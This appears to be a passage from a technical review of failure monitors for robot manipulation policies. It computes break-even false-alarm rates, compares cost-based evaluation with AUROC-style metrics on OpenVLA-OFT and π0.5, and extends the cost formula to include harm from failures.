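For example, let c be 0.001 resets, so that 1,000 steps cost as much as one reset. Failures last 220 steps, successes last 100, and false alarms come at step 50. The detector is ideal, catching every failure at step 0. If 10% of runs fail:

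- C = 0.1 + (0.1/0.9) × 1.22 = 0.236
- a correct alarm saves 0.22
- a false alarm costs 1 + 0.236 − 0.05 = 1.186
- f* = (0.1/0.9) × 0.22/1.186 = 2.1%

Each false alarm loses more than five times what a correct alarm saves, and there are nine successful runs for every failure. f* rises to 9.7% if half of all runs fail and drops to 0.2% if only 1% fail. A conformal threshold with a 0.2% target needs at least 499 successful runs for calibration.

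In the two main tests, which used OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, between 11% and 14% of runs failed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even an ideal detector's alarms would be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. Many of the detectors described so far had target false-alarm rates of 5% or more.

Real detectors have less room for false alarms because they miss some failures and detect others late. One simple monitor measures the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre from one saved moment to the next.

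| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 88% | 52% |
| Average alarm in failed runs | step 133 | step 129 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

With OpenVLA-OFT, acting on this monitor's alarms added 0.084 resets per completed task, a 28% increase. A timer that used no sensors and stopped every run still going at step 168 added only 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

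### Why the usual metrics approved these monitors

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared this cost test with five ordinary measures: three versions of AUROC, Seligmann and colleagues' measure combining precision with detection time, and the share of alarms that came before the horizon. They applied all six to 15 combinations of a real monitor and a test condition. A monitor passed if the 95% confidence interval for its result was entirely on the good side of a reference value. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests that used ordinary measures, but none of the 15 cost tests, which required a lower cost than never intervening.

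The researchers warn that these verdicts overlap and aren't independent tests. Even so, the gap has clear causes, since most accuracy measures ignore how rare failures are and how much is lost by responding to an alarm. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a version of balanced accuracy that gives less credit for later alarms. A detector that catches every failure immediately and flags 5% of successful runs would score 0.975 out of 1. In the example above, where 10% of runs fail, acting on its alarms would still lose more than ignoring them, because 5% is more than twice the break-even rate.

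Run length also inflated some of the scores. Every failure in the data was a timeout at step 220, so a program that only counted steps could separate failures from successes with an AUROC of 1. When the researchers used only the early part of each run, the AUROC of the hand-movement monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

Despite these results, some monitors may be worth acting on. In the weakened conditions, where failures were more common, a detector modelled on SAFE lowered the estimated cost in three of six tests, with the largest saving where 34% of runs failed. This tally required stronger evidence, with confidence intervals that allow for similarities between versions of the same task. Responding to an alarm with the recovery script instead of a reset also cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, though in the main tests none of the monitors was clearly better than going without one.

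Slowing down can be even less disruptive. Shangguan and colleagues made their arm move more slowly as the predicted risk rose. In one example, the arm dropped an object 0.86 seconds into a run that should have taken 1.2 seconds. With the adjustment, it finished safely in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8. A false alarm would delay this arm by a fraction of a second, so it could tolerate many more of them than a robot that has to start again.

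### Putting a price on harm

RESCUE's costs are time and resets. All the failures happened in simulation, where running out of time causes no damage or injury. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues acknowledge that real hardware may bring damage and other costs that the benchmark lacks, and that they chose the costs rather than measuring them in service. Their low break-even rates therefore apply to robots whose failures only waste time.

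Their formula can include harm, although the paper doesn't do this calculation. Suppose each failure causes harm worth H resets, and a correct alarm prevents it. A correct alarm then saves c(T_f − t₁) + H. The cost C also rises, because every undetected failure now costs 1 + cT_f + H. With H = 10 in the example where 10% of runs fail:

- C = 0.1 + (0.1/0.9) × 11.22 = 1.35
- a correct alarm saves 10.22
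- a false alarm costs 1 + 1.35 − 0.05 = 2.30
- f* = (0.1/0.9) × 10.22/2.30 = 49%

The next table gives the break-even rate for an ideal detector with and without this harm.

| Runs that fail | No harm | Harm worth 10 resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 49% |
| 50% | 9.7% | 83% |

These figures assume that every alarm comes in time and that stopping is harmless. If the alarm prevents the harm in only half of the failures, the 49% falls to about 25%. If the alarm always prevents the harm but each stop does damage equivalent to one reset, as when a humanoid falls because it was stopped, the 49% falls to about 31%.

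The calculation also requires measuring harm and lost time on a single scale. Guerin and colleagues avoid this by reporting Safety Gain and Availability Cost separately. It may be reasonable to count a broken glass as 10 resets, but there is no obvious number for an injured person. A team can instead calculate how harmful a failure must be for acting on the alarms to be worthwhile. For the monitor with 90% detection, 5% false alarms and a 1% failure rate, the harm must equal about six resets, assuming its alarms come immediately and the other losses are the same. If a failure would do more harm than that, the robot should stop at every alarm, even though 85% of the alarms are false.
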